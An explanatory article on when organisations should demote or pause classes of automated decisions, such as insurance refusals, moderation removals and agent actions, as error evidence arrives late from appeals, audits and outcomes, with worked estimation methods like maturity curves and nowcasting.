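# Demoting or pausing automated decisions when errors come to light late

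## What does it mean to demote or pause a class of automated decisions?

Many organisations let software make decisions that staff once made case by case, such as whether to refund a purchase, suspend a benefit, take down a post or renew a prescription. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the organisation often learns which ones weeks or months later, when an appeal succeeds, an auditor reopens a file or a borrower stops paying. Meanwhile the software keeps making decisions of the same kind. Demoting a class of automated decisions means giving the software less freedom over that kind of decision while the decisions continue. Pausing the class means stopping the software from making them until someone clears it to resume. The organisation usually has to choose before it has most of the evidence.

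Online platforms must choose whether to demote or pause automated decisions that remove posts and suspend accounts. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that about 30% of those challenges succeeded. Benefit agencies face the same choice over decisions that suspend or cut payments people live on. Lenders let software approve or decline credit, and see the consequences only as borrowers repay or fail to. Health services use risk scores to decide which patients a clinician sees first. Operators of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as restarting a server or changing code, must decide how much each agent may do without asking.

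A hypothetical insurer's system automatically refuses 100,000 claims a month, about 3,300 a day. The insurer tolerates an error rate of at most 2%, or 2,000 wrong refusals a month. The error rate is the share of decisions that a careful full review would reverse. Nobody reviews every refusal that way, so the insurer can only estimate it. The insurer can directly count the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed refusals that it reverses, but this may differ from the error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people it refused. For the same reason, the platforms' 30% does not mean that 30% of all their moderation decisions were wrong. Evidence about a refusal usually takes about three weeks to reach the insurer.

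### Classes, levels and fallbacks

A decision class is a set of automated decisions that an organisation governs together, such as the insurer's refusals. The boundary matters because a good record with one kind of decision is poor evidence about another. In an example from server maintenance, Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the same system can safely replace login credentials. Pooling the two can also mislead, since the combined rate may stay steady while one class improves and the other gets worse. Jarmak also treats a track record as specific to the configuration that produced it, so the record may no longer apply after a new model version or a changed prompt. Within a class, a cohort is a subgroup of decisions that share a feature, such as region, language or product.

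The autonomy level of a class is how far it may run without a person. Applied to the insurer, the four levels look like this:

| Autonomy level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Issues no refusals | Handle the claims themselves, or leave them to another fallback |
| Human approval first | Proposes a refusal | Approve or reject it before the customer hears anything |
| Automatic with later review | Refuses the claim | Check refusals afterwards and reverse wrong ones |
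| Fully automatic | Refuses the claim | Step in only on an appeal, an audit or an alarm |

Other schemes divide the scale differently. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes five levels of autonomy for agents that repair Microsoft's Azure cloud network. They range from an advisory mode, in which the agent only suggests actions, to one in which it refines its own procedures. The middle three correspond closely to prior approval, later review and full autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. The insurer can therefore lower the autonomy level of its automated refusals while it is still unsure why errors rose, or whether they rose at all.

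A demotion moves a class to a lower level while its decisions continue. The insurer might let the system keep drafting refusals but require a claims handler to approve each one. A pause stops the class's decisions until someone clears it to resume. In the Azure system, too many failures in one category of incident demote the agent for that category alone, while a spike across all categories can send the whole system back to advisory mode. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about coding agents, likewise grants autonomy for one class of tasks at a time and withdraws it when test runs or production evidence push a measure past its threshold.

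The fallback is whatever handles the decisions after a restriction: human reviewers, an older system, or no action at all. It deserves as much attention as the level of restriction. If the insurer pauses its refusals, 3,300 claims a day still need an answer, and "no action" could mean paying them all or leaving them all to wait. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes the fallback in its definition of a deployment. A system without a specified fallback receives the status "unprofiled", which means no reliability claim is available for it. The paper also lists real-time card-fraud checks, where a model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds. No person can approve decisions that fast, so the realistic fallback for this class is a simpler set of automatic rules.

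### How a restriction differs from other repairs

When a customer wins an appeal, the insurer corrects one refusal, but the system can still refuse the next similar claim on the same grounds. Demoting or pausing this class of decisions changes how the insurer handles future claims but leaves past refusals in place. The insurer still has to decide whether to reopen them.

A demotion changes what the organisation allows the model to do without changing the model itself. Retraining does change the model, but it is slower, partly because it needs the evidence that arrives late. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) separates the two in its design for workplace agents. An agent loses autonomy over a skill as soon as the share of its outputs needing human correction passes a limit, but the underlying model changes only after enough corrections have accumulated. A retrained model also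 starts without a track record, so the insurer has a reason to keep the class at a lower level for a while after retraining.

Raising the confidence threshold looks more like a demotion because it also sends more cases to people, but the model's own score still determines which cases it decides alone. If the insurer raises the threshold for automatic refusals from 0.90 to 0.95, the system refuses fewer claims by itself. This helps only to the extent that the score still indicates how likely a refusal is to be correct.

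Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found that scores can lose that meaning unnoticed. The study followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with models and thresholds unchanged. One system predicted which inpatients would deteriorate. In the first six months, its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks match observed ones, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 over the same period and later to 0.71. The model still ranked patients roughly correctly, but a given score no longer stood for the same risk. Four systems in one organisation cannot show how common this is, but they show why a stricter threshold may offer less protection than expected.

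In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) separates a model's score from the authority to act on it. The score sorts payments into candidate groups for automatic approval or blocking. Recent audits of randomly chosen cases then determine which groups the system may decide alone, and analysts handle the rest. If the audits don't support automatic blocking for any group, the system stops blocking payments automatically, regardless of the model's confidence.

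These measures can work together. According to Kopanitsa, a hospital can change thresholds, recalibrate the model, repair the surrounding workflow or suspend the model before outcomes confirm a problem, and retrain or retire it after they do.

### How long the evidence takes

Evidence lag is the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval a "blind period". Its length depends on the field and on what an organisation accepts as evidence.

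Errors in decisions about card payments are among the faster ones to come to light. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of that card. Only 1% of blocks came within an hour and 30% within a day. A large majority came within a week to ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud. Genuine payments probably account for part of the difference. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that fraudulent payments are identified quickly, while most genuine ones count as genuine only after a fixed period without a complaint. Disputes can take even longer. Under the rule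 described in Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a customer of an insolvent merchant could dispute undelivered goods up to 120 days after the expected delivery, and no later than 540 days after the transaction.

Appeals take weeks to decide, and people may file them late. In the United States, a patient has 180 days to contest a health insurer's refusal, according to the government's consumer guidance *Internal appeals*. The insurer must then decide within 30 days if the patient has not yet received the care, or within 60 days if the patient has. KFF's *Marketplace Basics* (2025) gives the same limits. If a patient appeals on the last day, the answer could come eight months after the refusal. The three weeks in the example are a typical lag, but some errors take much longer to come to light, so a refusal that nobody has contested after three weeks may still turn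 out to be wrong.

A loan can take months or years to count as a failure. *LendNova* (2026), a study of credit-card lending, counts a borrower as delinquent after 90 days of missed payments within 18 months of opening the account. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses data from the Danish mortgage lender Nykredit and, in line with banking rules, looks for default over the following 12 months. Mortgages can fail years later. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) took default within seven years as its target and compared loans by year of issue, or vintage. Models that treated every loan that had not yet defaulted as a good one typically underpredicted default rates for the six youngest vintages by 59% to 66%. Recent decisions look better than they are when most of their failures have yet to happen. Some outcomes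 are never observed, because an applicant whom the lender turned down cannot default. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats such missing outcomes as a separate problem from delay.

Lags in medicine cover almost the whole range. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the typical lag was 24 to 72 hours for a transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a diagnosis of sepsis, 7 to 30 days for complications after a scan and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that outcomes such as death or a second cancer require much longer follow-up, and Solozobov puts the lag for some clinical predictions at years.

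The insurer's evidence will always describe the past, however long it waits. Deng proves that unless one assumes some limit on how decisions without a verdict may differ from those that have one, the same records are consistent with every current automated decision being right and with every one being wrong. Deng proposes stating this assumption openly, as a maximum speed at which the error rate can rise, and allowing a margin for the age of the evidence. If the insurer assumes a rise of at most 0.2 percentage points a week and its evidence is three weeks old on average, the margin is 0.6 points. To trust that the error rate for current refusals is at most 2%, it then needs evidence that the rate for past refusals was at most 1.4%.

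### Two mistakes and the price of waiting

If the insurer restricts a class that the system was handling acceptably, staff take on extra work, customers wait longer for answers, and the fallback may make errors of its own. Solozobov adds that repeated false alarms erode trust in the monitoring and can trigger needless retraining. If the insurer leaves a bad class running, wrong refusals accumulate, and each one leaves a person without money or treatment that the policy should have covered.

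Suppose the insurer picks refusals at random for full review and receives 20 verdicts a day, each on a refusal three weeks old. It restricts the class if more than 3% of the verdicts find an error. If the class is sound, with a true error rate of 1.5%, the insurer has a 6% chance of restricting it by bad luck when it decides after 100 verdicts, and a less than 1% chance when it decides after 400.

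Now suppose that the true rate has jumped to 5%. Every day the system issues about 100 more wrong refusals than the insurer tolerates. The first verdicts on refusals from after the jump arrive three weeks later, the hundredth on about day 26 and the four-hundredth on about day 41. The detection delay, the time between a real rise in errors and the alarm, is therefore at least 26 days under the quick rule and 41 under the patient one. By then the excess has reached about 2,600 wrong refusals under the quick rule and 4,100 under the patient one. The patient rule reduces the chance that the sample clears a bad class from 26% to under 5%, but during the additional 15 days another 1,500 people are wrongly refused beyond the tolerated number. Under either rule, the insurer could not have learned of the jump from reviews during the first three weeks.

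The trade-off between the two mistakes also appears in real data. Yin and colleagues ran a standard change detector on US mortgage defaults and corrected the figures for loans too new to have defaulted. The correction cut false reports of falling default rates from 15 to between 2 and 4, but it also made the detector miss more real changes. The most elaborate version of the correction raised the total of false and missed alarms from 15 to 17. On small-business loans and federal civil court cases, the same kind of correction reduced that total. Better use of late evidence can therefore reduce both mistakes at once, but the mortgage result shows that this isn't guaranteed.

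## What do appeals, audits and outcomes reveal about errors?

The insurer can find wrong refusals when customers appeal, auditors reopen files, or later events show what a decision led to. These sources cover different refusals, so even with many cases from one source, the insurer may learn little about the refusals that source misses.

### Appeals

An appeal happens only if the person who received the decision suspects a mistake and has the time and paperwork to contest it. Some people have no right to appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, for example, notes that users can appeal removals except where there are extreme safety concerns.

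Let a be the share of refusals that customers appeal, r the share of those that the insurer overturns, and u the unknown share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If the insurer judges every appeal correctly, then:

error rate = a·r + (1 − a)·u

The error rate among unappealed refusals, u, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall error rate lies between a·r and a·r + (1 − a). Suppose customers appeal 4% of the insurer's 100,000 monthly refusals (a) and the insurer overturns half of those (r). That gives 2,000 wrong refusals, or 2% of the total. Nobody has checked the other 96,000, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if they are all sound, to 98%, if they are all wrong. The lower bound already equals the insurer's tolerance, so a single wrong refusal among the 96,000 would put the class over the limit.

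Mistakes in judging appeals shift these bounds. If the insurer upholds some refusals it should have overturned, the true rate could exceed the upper bound. If it overturns some correct refusals, perhaps because the customer has since supplied a missing document, the lower bound is too high.

The overturn rate can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the insurer adds an appeal link to its refusal letters and the number of appeals doubles to 8,000. If only 20% of the new appeals succeed, successful appeals rise from 2,000 to 2,800, while the overturn rate falls from 50% to 35%. An insurer that watched only the overturn rate would think the system had improved, even though its decisions were the same as before.

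Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people, often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could therefore have been anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. These figures illustrate how appeals work as evidence, but they don't measure the accuracy of automated refusals, because clinical staff make many of the decisions.

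Official figures for one type of care also leave the error rate uncertain. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and that the insurers overturned 95% of those. If the insurers judged the appeals correctly, between 17% and 99% of all the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

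A class of decisions with a higher overturn rate on appeal can have a smaller share of proven errors if fewer people appeal. In KFF's 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, the publicly run program, appeals succeeded in 64% of cases about medical equipment and supplies and 26% of cases about ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5% of the equipment denials, against 19.6% of the ambulance denials, so successful appeals came to about 1% of all equipment denials and 5% of all ambulance denials. The unappealed equipment denials could still include many more errors.

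The result also depends on who judges the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts large insurers' overturn rates in 2025 at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In all three, the insurer judges the first appeal, but in Medicare Advantage any denial it upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more closely the first time. Part of the gap between the programs may therefore come from the appeals process. Nobody can calculate bounds from the 2025 figures, because insurers must publish the overturn rate but not the number of appeals.

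### Random audits

A random audit picks cases by chance, so a wrong refusal is equally likely to be reviewed whether or not the customer would have complained. Suppose the insurer draws 400 of its 96,000 unappealed refusals at random and reviewers find 12 of them wrong, so u is estimated at 3%. The estimated error rate for all refusals is then 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.03, or about 4.9%. At that rate, the insurer wrongly refuses about 4,900 claims a month, and appeals correct 2,000 of them. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because it rests on only 12 errors and some of the 96,000 customers may still appeal.

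The audit narrows the possible error rate from a range of 96 percentage points to a usable estimate. It also shows how unusual the appealed cases were, since half of those refusals were wrong, compared with 3% of the others.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the HHS inspector general (OIG), reports an audit of this kind. Auditors collected every denial that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew a stratified random sample, which means they divided the denials into groups and sampled each group separately. They took 50 of the 5,177 prior authorization denials at the two insurers with the most denials, and 120 of the 2,514 at the nine with the fewest. This spared the large insurers a heavy load of file requests. Each sampled case stood for about 104 denials in the first group and about 21 in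 the second, so the auditors weighted the results to match.

An estimated 13.3% of the prior authorization requests that insurers denied met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Within three months, the insurers had reversed about a fifth of these wrong denials, or 2.8% of all denials. In the sample, they reversed every wrong denial that someone had appealed, so the errors that remained were ones nobody had contested.

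The audit casts doubt on using the share of denials overturned on appeal as a lower bound on errors. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and insurers overturned more than eight in ten of those, or more than 6% of all denials. The auditors' figure for denials that were both wrong and reversed was less than half that. The two sources cover different periods and insurers, and some reversals came after the auditors' three-month period. But some overturned denials may also have been correct given the documents the insurer had at the time. KFF warns that a reversal can reflect missing paperwork.

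An audit can also correct the number of denials used to calculate an insurer's error rate. The same auditors sampled 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. They excluded 67, including duplicates and bills that providers had sent only for the record. This lowered the estimated number of payment denials from about 270,000 to 160,000. An insurer that counted such entries as decisions would understate its error rate.

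A single file can expose a fault that affects many others. In one payment denial that auditors sampled, software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for a provider and treated the provider as outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and told them it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

Auditors who look for such faults often choose suspicious cases on purpose. HHS OIG advised Medicare's administrators to consider targeting types of care with a history of inappropriate denials, since this makes errors easier to find. But a targeted sample doesn't show how common errors are in the whole class. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a related problem: insurers that investigate only the claims their model finds most suspicious can get the wrong picture of fraud, because they never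 check the fraudulent claims that the model misses. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for suspicious ones. This worked in its simulations, but the paper doesn't prove that it always will. An insurer can also weight the results to estimate the overall fraud rate, if every claim had some chance of selection and the insurer recorded that chance.

### Meta's precision metric and reviewer error

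Meta has reviewers label a random sample of content to measure how often it removes posts by mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed or otherwise restricted content that broke the rules, so a precision of 91% means that 9% of that content was removed or restricted by mistake. Meta reports the result as a 95% confidence interval.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier figures are only minimums. The metric covers most of Meta's enforcement, including decisions by human reviewers, so it doesn't measure the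 error rate of any one automated system.

Meta also announced in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure counts the same mistakes as the precision figures but divides them by everything people posted. An organisation deciding whether to restrict automated removals needs the share of removals that were wrong, and it also needs figures for short periods. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period, while the rate for the rest of the quarter stayed steady.

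A figure for the whole platform can also hide a category with many errors. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so overall precision mostly reflects spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company counts wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for each type of harm, multiplying each error rate by the number of removals and adding the results. If a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, which assumes that the small category resembles the rest of that group. The insurer has the same difficulty with small categories. If 2,000 of its monthly refusals concern hospital stays, a simple random sample of 400 will include only about eight of them. Stratified sampling would let it review more.

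Reviewers' mistakes also distort audit results. When errors are rare, wrongly condemning sound decisions distorts the estimate more than missing bad ones, because there are many more sound decisions to misjudge. Suppose the insurer's true error rate is 2%, and a reviewer misses 10% of wrong refusals and mistakenly condemns 2% of sound ones. The measured error rate will be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3.8%. This is almost twice the insurer's limit, even though the class's true error rate is within it.

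Meta sometimes has two people label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. If three reviewers with the error rates above made their mistakes independently, a majority would mark as wrong only about 0.1% of sound refusals and miss about 3% of wrong ones. The audit would then report an error rate of about 2.1%. Real reviewers share training and instructions, so they will make some of the same mistakes and the benefit will be smaller.

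The Medicare auditors used a check that takes less work. If the first physician considered the care unnecessary, the denial normally stood. If that physician considered it necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians had to reach consensus. For the insurer, a similar rule would mean rechecking 12 refusals instead of 400. The rule corrects most false findings of error but misses most of the errors that the first reviewer missed, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

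Adding reviewers cannot settle what counts as an error. Some insurers in the Medicare audit had required an X-ray before they would approve a more advanced scan, although Medicare's rules did not require one. Medicare's administrators told the auditor, HHS OIG, that insurers may add clinical criteria that don't contradict the coverage rules, but HHS OIG could not determine whether the administrators would consider some of these denials inappropriate. It could judge only from the records insurers supplied, and it published its findings in April 2022, almost three years after the denials.

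A change in how reviewers label cases can also look like a change in the system. Meta attributed increases in the audited prevalence of certain kinds of harmful content largely to new training and review procedures that altered how people labelled the samples. An error rate could rise for the same reason, so before the insurer demotes a class over a sudden rise in audited errors, it could ask its reviewers to relabel a set of old cases and see whether their standards have changed.

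### Outcomes and selective labels

An outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan, can replace a reviewer's opinion as evidence of whether a decision was right. But the decision itself may prevent the outcome, as when a lender turns an applicant down. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which takes the term from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that a court can observe whether a released defendant commits another offence, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released.

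When a class of decisions consists entirely of refusals, no applicant in it has a repayment record, so outcomes alone are consistent with any error rate from 0% to 100%. Accepted applicants' records can't stand in for the missing ones, because the lender accepted those applicants for looking safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which every applicant the model accepts turns out well. If models are judged only on those applicants, the one with the most extreme available setting scores best, and the data contain no evidence against it.

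By approving a small share of applicants at random, a lender can learn how often those it normally refuses would repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The loans Monedo accepted in the normal way greatly understated how often applicants overall would fall behind. Of those 39,579 applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of those fell at least three months behind.

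A lender that judges its model on accepted loans can make large errors. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, this method predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but about 21% did. They then tested corrections on Monedo's real data. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the whole population helped little overall. Estimating the missing outcomes from existing credit scores worked much better, reducing the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers could establish this only because they had the randomly approved loans for comparison.

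A lender could measure wrong refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants its system refuses and counting how many repay. Suppose the system refuses 10,000 applicants a month and the lender approves 100 of them at random. If 30 repay, about 30% of all the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender bears the losses on the other 70 loans and waits months to learn who repays.

In some fields this experiment is unacceptable, since few courts would release defendants at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what existing records can establish instead. If the judge relied on information missing from the records, the records yield only a range of possible values, much as appeals do. A single estimate requires assuming that the records contain everything linking the decision to the outcome and that every kind of defendant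 had some chance of release.

Even complete outcomes are better at showing whether a lending rule works across many applicants than whether one decision was correct. A borrower may lose a job and default on a loan that any careful reviewer would have approved. Outcomes help the insurer even less. Paying 100 randomly chosen claims that the system would have refused would not show whether the policies covered them. Someone would have to review the files, so the insurer has to rely mainly on random audits, with appeals as a supplement.

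| Source | Lag | Bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Weeks to decide, and months more if people file late | Miss errors that nobody contests; vary with who judges them | Effort for the people who appeal, and staff time for each case |
| Random audits | Days or weeks if reviewers are available; years for some official audits | Little bias in selection, but reviewers make mistakes and files may be incomplete | Expert time for every case, and more when several reviewers check it |
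| Outcomes | Days for some card fraud, years for mortgages | Missing for people whom the system refused; luck affects single cases | Little for accepted cases; losses on any random approvals |

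## How can the error rate be estimated while evidence is still arriving?

The insurer's most recent refusals tend to have the fewest known errors, even when the system is getting worse, because most of the errors in them have yet to come to light. For example, a customer whose claim the system refused yesterday may not have opened the letter yet.

Epidemiologists face the same bias when they estimate how deadly a new disease is, because some patients who will die are still alive. According to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, deaths from SARS in Hong Kong were 5.3% of known cases on 17 April 2003 but 17.0% by the end of the outbreak. The bias is worse when an outbreak grows quickly. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example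 in which cases double every two weeks and each death is reported three weeks after the case. Cases double one and a half times in those three weeks, so dividing reported deaths by reported cases understates the risk by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. An insurer that rapidly extended automatic refusals to more claims would underestimate its error rate in the same way, because most of its refusals would be too recent for their errors to have surfaced.

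### Counting by decision date

Most of the errors reported in a given week come from refusals that the insurer issued earlier. Dividing that week's reported errors by the decisions made that week gives the easiest statistic to produce, but the two counts cover different decisions.

Suppose the insurer issues 23,000 refusals a week, 2% of them are wrong, and every wrong refusal eventually comes to light, a tenth of them within the first week. While nothing changes, 460 errors come to light each week, and dividing by 23,000 gives the correct rate of 2%. If the insurer then doubles its weekly refusals at the same error rate, only 46 more errors come to light in the first week. The calculated rate falls to 506 out of 46,000, or 1.1%, and the system seems to have improved. If instead the volume stays the same and the error rate jumps to 5%, the calculated rate rises only to 2.3% in the first week,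 because most of the errors reported that week come from earlier refusals, when the error rate was still 2%.

*Novel methods for estimating the instantaneous and overall COVID-19 case fatality risk*, which studies deaths in English care homes, describes the same problem in epidemics. Dividing a day's deaths by that day's cases gives the fatality risk only if the number of cases stays constant. Where records link each death to an earlier positive test, researchers can follow cohorts of cases instead.

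The insurer can estimate the error rate by grouping overturned refusals by the week the system issued them. Each week then has a fixed number of refusals and a count of errors that rises as evidence arrives. A refusal issued in March and found to be wrong in June adds to the count for March, not June. The method requires both the date of each wrong decision and the date someone found the error.

### Projecting the final error rate

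Counting errors by decision date separates the vintages, but the error rates of recent vintages are still understated because some of their errors haven't surfaced yet. To correct for this, the insurer needs a maturity curve, which gives the share of a vintage's eventual errors that have usually surfaced by each age.

The curve comes from old vintages whose evidence is nearly complete. Under the US appeal rules described earlier, an answer can arrive eight months after the refusal, so the insurer might use vintages at least that old. It looks up how many errors it had found in each one at two weeks, four weeks and so on, adds up the columns and divides by the final total:

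| Old weekly vintage | Found by 2 weeks | Found by 4 weeks | Found by 8 weeks | Found by 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 | 300 | 420 | 470 |
| Second | 135 | 295 | 410 | 450 |
| Third | 139 | 302 | 412 | 460 |
| Total | 414 | 897 | 1,242 | 1,380 |
| Share of final total | 30% | 65% | 90% | 100% |

The insurer then divides what it has found in a young vintage by the share it would expect to have found by that age:

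projected error rate = errors found so far ÷ (decisions in the vintage × expected share found)

Suppose 138 errors have surfaced so far in a two-week-old vintage of 23,000 refusals, a rate of 0.6%. If 30% of errors have usually surfaced by two weeks, the projected rate is 0.6% ÷ 0.30 = 2.0%, exactly the insurer's limit. If only 20% have usually surfaced by then, the projected rate is 3.0%, well over the limit. The decision to restrict the class may therefore depend as much on the maturity curve as on the number of errors found.

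The insurer can also pool several young vintages. Suppose the four newest are one, two, three and four weeks old, and 10%, 30%, 50% and 65% of their errors should have surfaced. Each contains 23,000 refusals, for a total of 92,000. Weighting the refusals by these percentages gives 23,000 × (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.65), or 35,650. If the insurer has found 713 errors in the four vintages, the projected rate is 713 divided by 35,650, or 2.0%. Dividing by all 92,000 refusals gives only 0.8%. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* describes a similar correction for deaths, which weights past cases by the usual time from illness to death.

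The projection is less reliable for younger vintages. At one week, when 10% of errors have surfaced, the projection multiplies the number of errors found by ten. A vintage with a true rate of 2% would then show about 46 errors, and chance alone could easily move the projected rate to anywhere between 1.4% and 2.6%. At two weeks, the range narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Both ranges assume the maturity curve is right.

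A maturity curve also accounts only for errors that eventually surface. In the earlier audit example, even a perfect correction for late appeals would give an error rate of 2.0%, while the estimated rate was 4.9%.

### Chain ladders, survival curves and nowcasts

The insurer's actuaries probably use this kind of correction already, because insurers have to set money aside for events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. The chain-ladder method estimates the number of these unreported claims from factors that reflect how past claims came in (*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, 2025).

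In the table above, errors grew by a factor of 897 ÷ 414 = 2.17 between two and four weeks, by 1.38 between four and eight weeks, and by 1.11 after that. Multiplying 138 errors by all three factors gives 460, or 2.0% of the vintage, the same answer as before. Working in steps means a vintage only five weeks old can contribute to the first factor, so the insurer doesn't have to wait eight months to learn that errors have begun to surface faster or more slowly in the first month.

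The theory comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event. A refusal that hasn't been overturned after two weeks is "censored", meaning the insurer knows only that it hasn't been reversed yet. Most refusals are sound and will never be reversed, so the insurer can't tell from a young vintage alone whether few errors exist or many are still hidden. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for epidemic data, combines the actuaries' method with a quantity from survival analysis called the reverse-time hazard. For the insurer, this would be the share of the errors found by a given age that surfaced in the latest interval. Of the 1,242 errors found by eight weeks, 345 surfaced after week four, or about 28%. Dividing 1 by the remaining share (897 of 1,242) gives about 1.38, the chain-ladder factor for the same interval. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019)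 derives the chain ladder from a more general model that treats unreported events as missing data.

Epidemiologists call the calculation nowcasting, because it estimates the present from incomplete reports. They arrange cases in a "reporting triangle", with one row for each date and one column for each length of delay. The most recent rows have gaps because some reports haven't arrived yet. Nowcasting fills these gaps with estimates, which *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes as turning the triangle into a square. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four cases have arrived for the latest date and 40% of cases usually arrive that quickly, so the projected total is 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 cases.

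To find out how wrong such projections can be, Johnson and colleagues repeat the calculation for past dates, using only what was known then, and compare the results with the counts that eventually arrived. In their tests on German COVID-19 hospitalisations and English norovirus cases, the corrected figures were better than the uncorrected ones, and the final German count fell within the 95% prediction interval 96% of the time. The insurer could test its maturity curve the same way before relying on it.

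Applying one curve to everyone also caused problems in those tests. Hospitalisations of German children under five took 3.7 days on average to appear in the data, against 5.9 days for adults aged 35 to 59. When the researchers used the national delays to project the figures for young children, the error score more than doubled, mainly because the projections were too high. If the insurer's customers in one region appeal faster than the rest, a shared curve would exaggerate that region's error rate. But a separate curve for a small cohort fluctuates because it is based on few errors. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) addresses this for flu-like illness in Brazil by letting delays differ between regions while using data from other regions to inform each region's estimate.

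### When past delays mislead

All these methods assume that errors in the new vintages will surface about as quickly as errors in the old ones did. Changes to appeal rules, publicity and backlogs can each make this assumption false.

A new appeal link in the insurer's refusal letters could lead customers to complain sooner. If 45% of errors now surface within two weeks instead of 30%, a vintage with a true error rate of 2.0% will show a rate of 0.9% after two weeks. Dividing this by the old curve's 30% gives an estimate of 3.0%, and the insurer might restrict a sound class.

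A backlog in the appeals department makes the estimate too low instead. If only 20% of errors have surfaced at two weeks, a vintage with a true error rate of 3.0% shows 0.6%, and the old curve projects 2.0%. Underestimating is more dangerous because a backlog is likely to form just when the system starts making more errors and more people appeal. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* notes that delays in disease reports also change with the burden on health authorities.

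Publicity can make customers appeal sooner and can prompt appeals from some who would otherwise have done nothing. The insurer then finds a larger share of its errors, even if the system makes no more of them than before. A shorter appeal deadline lowers that share by cutting off late appeals that the old curve includes.

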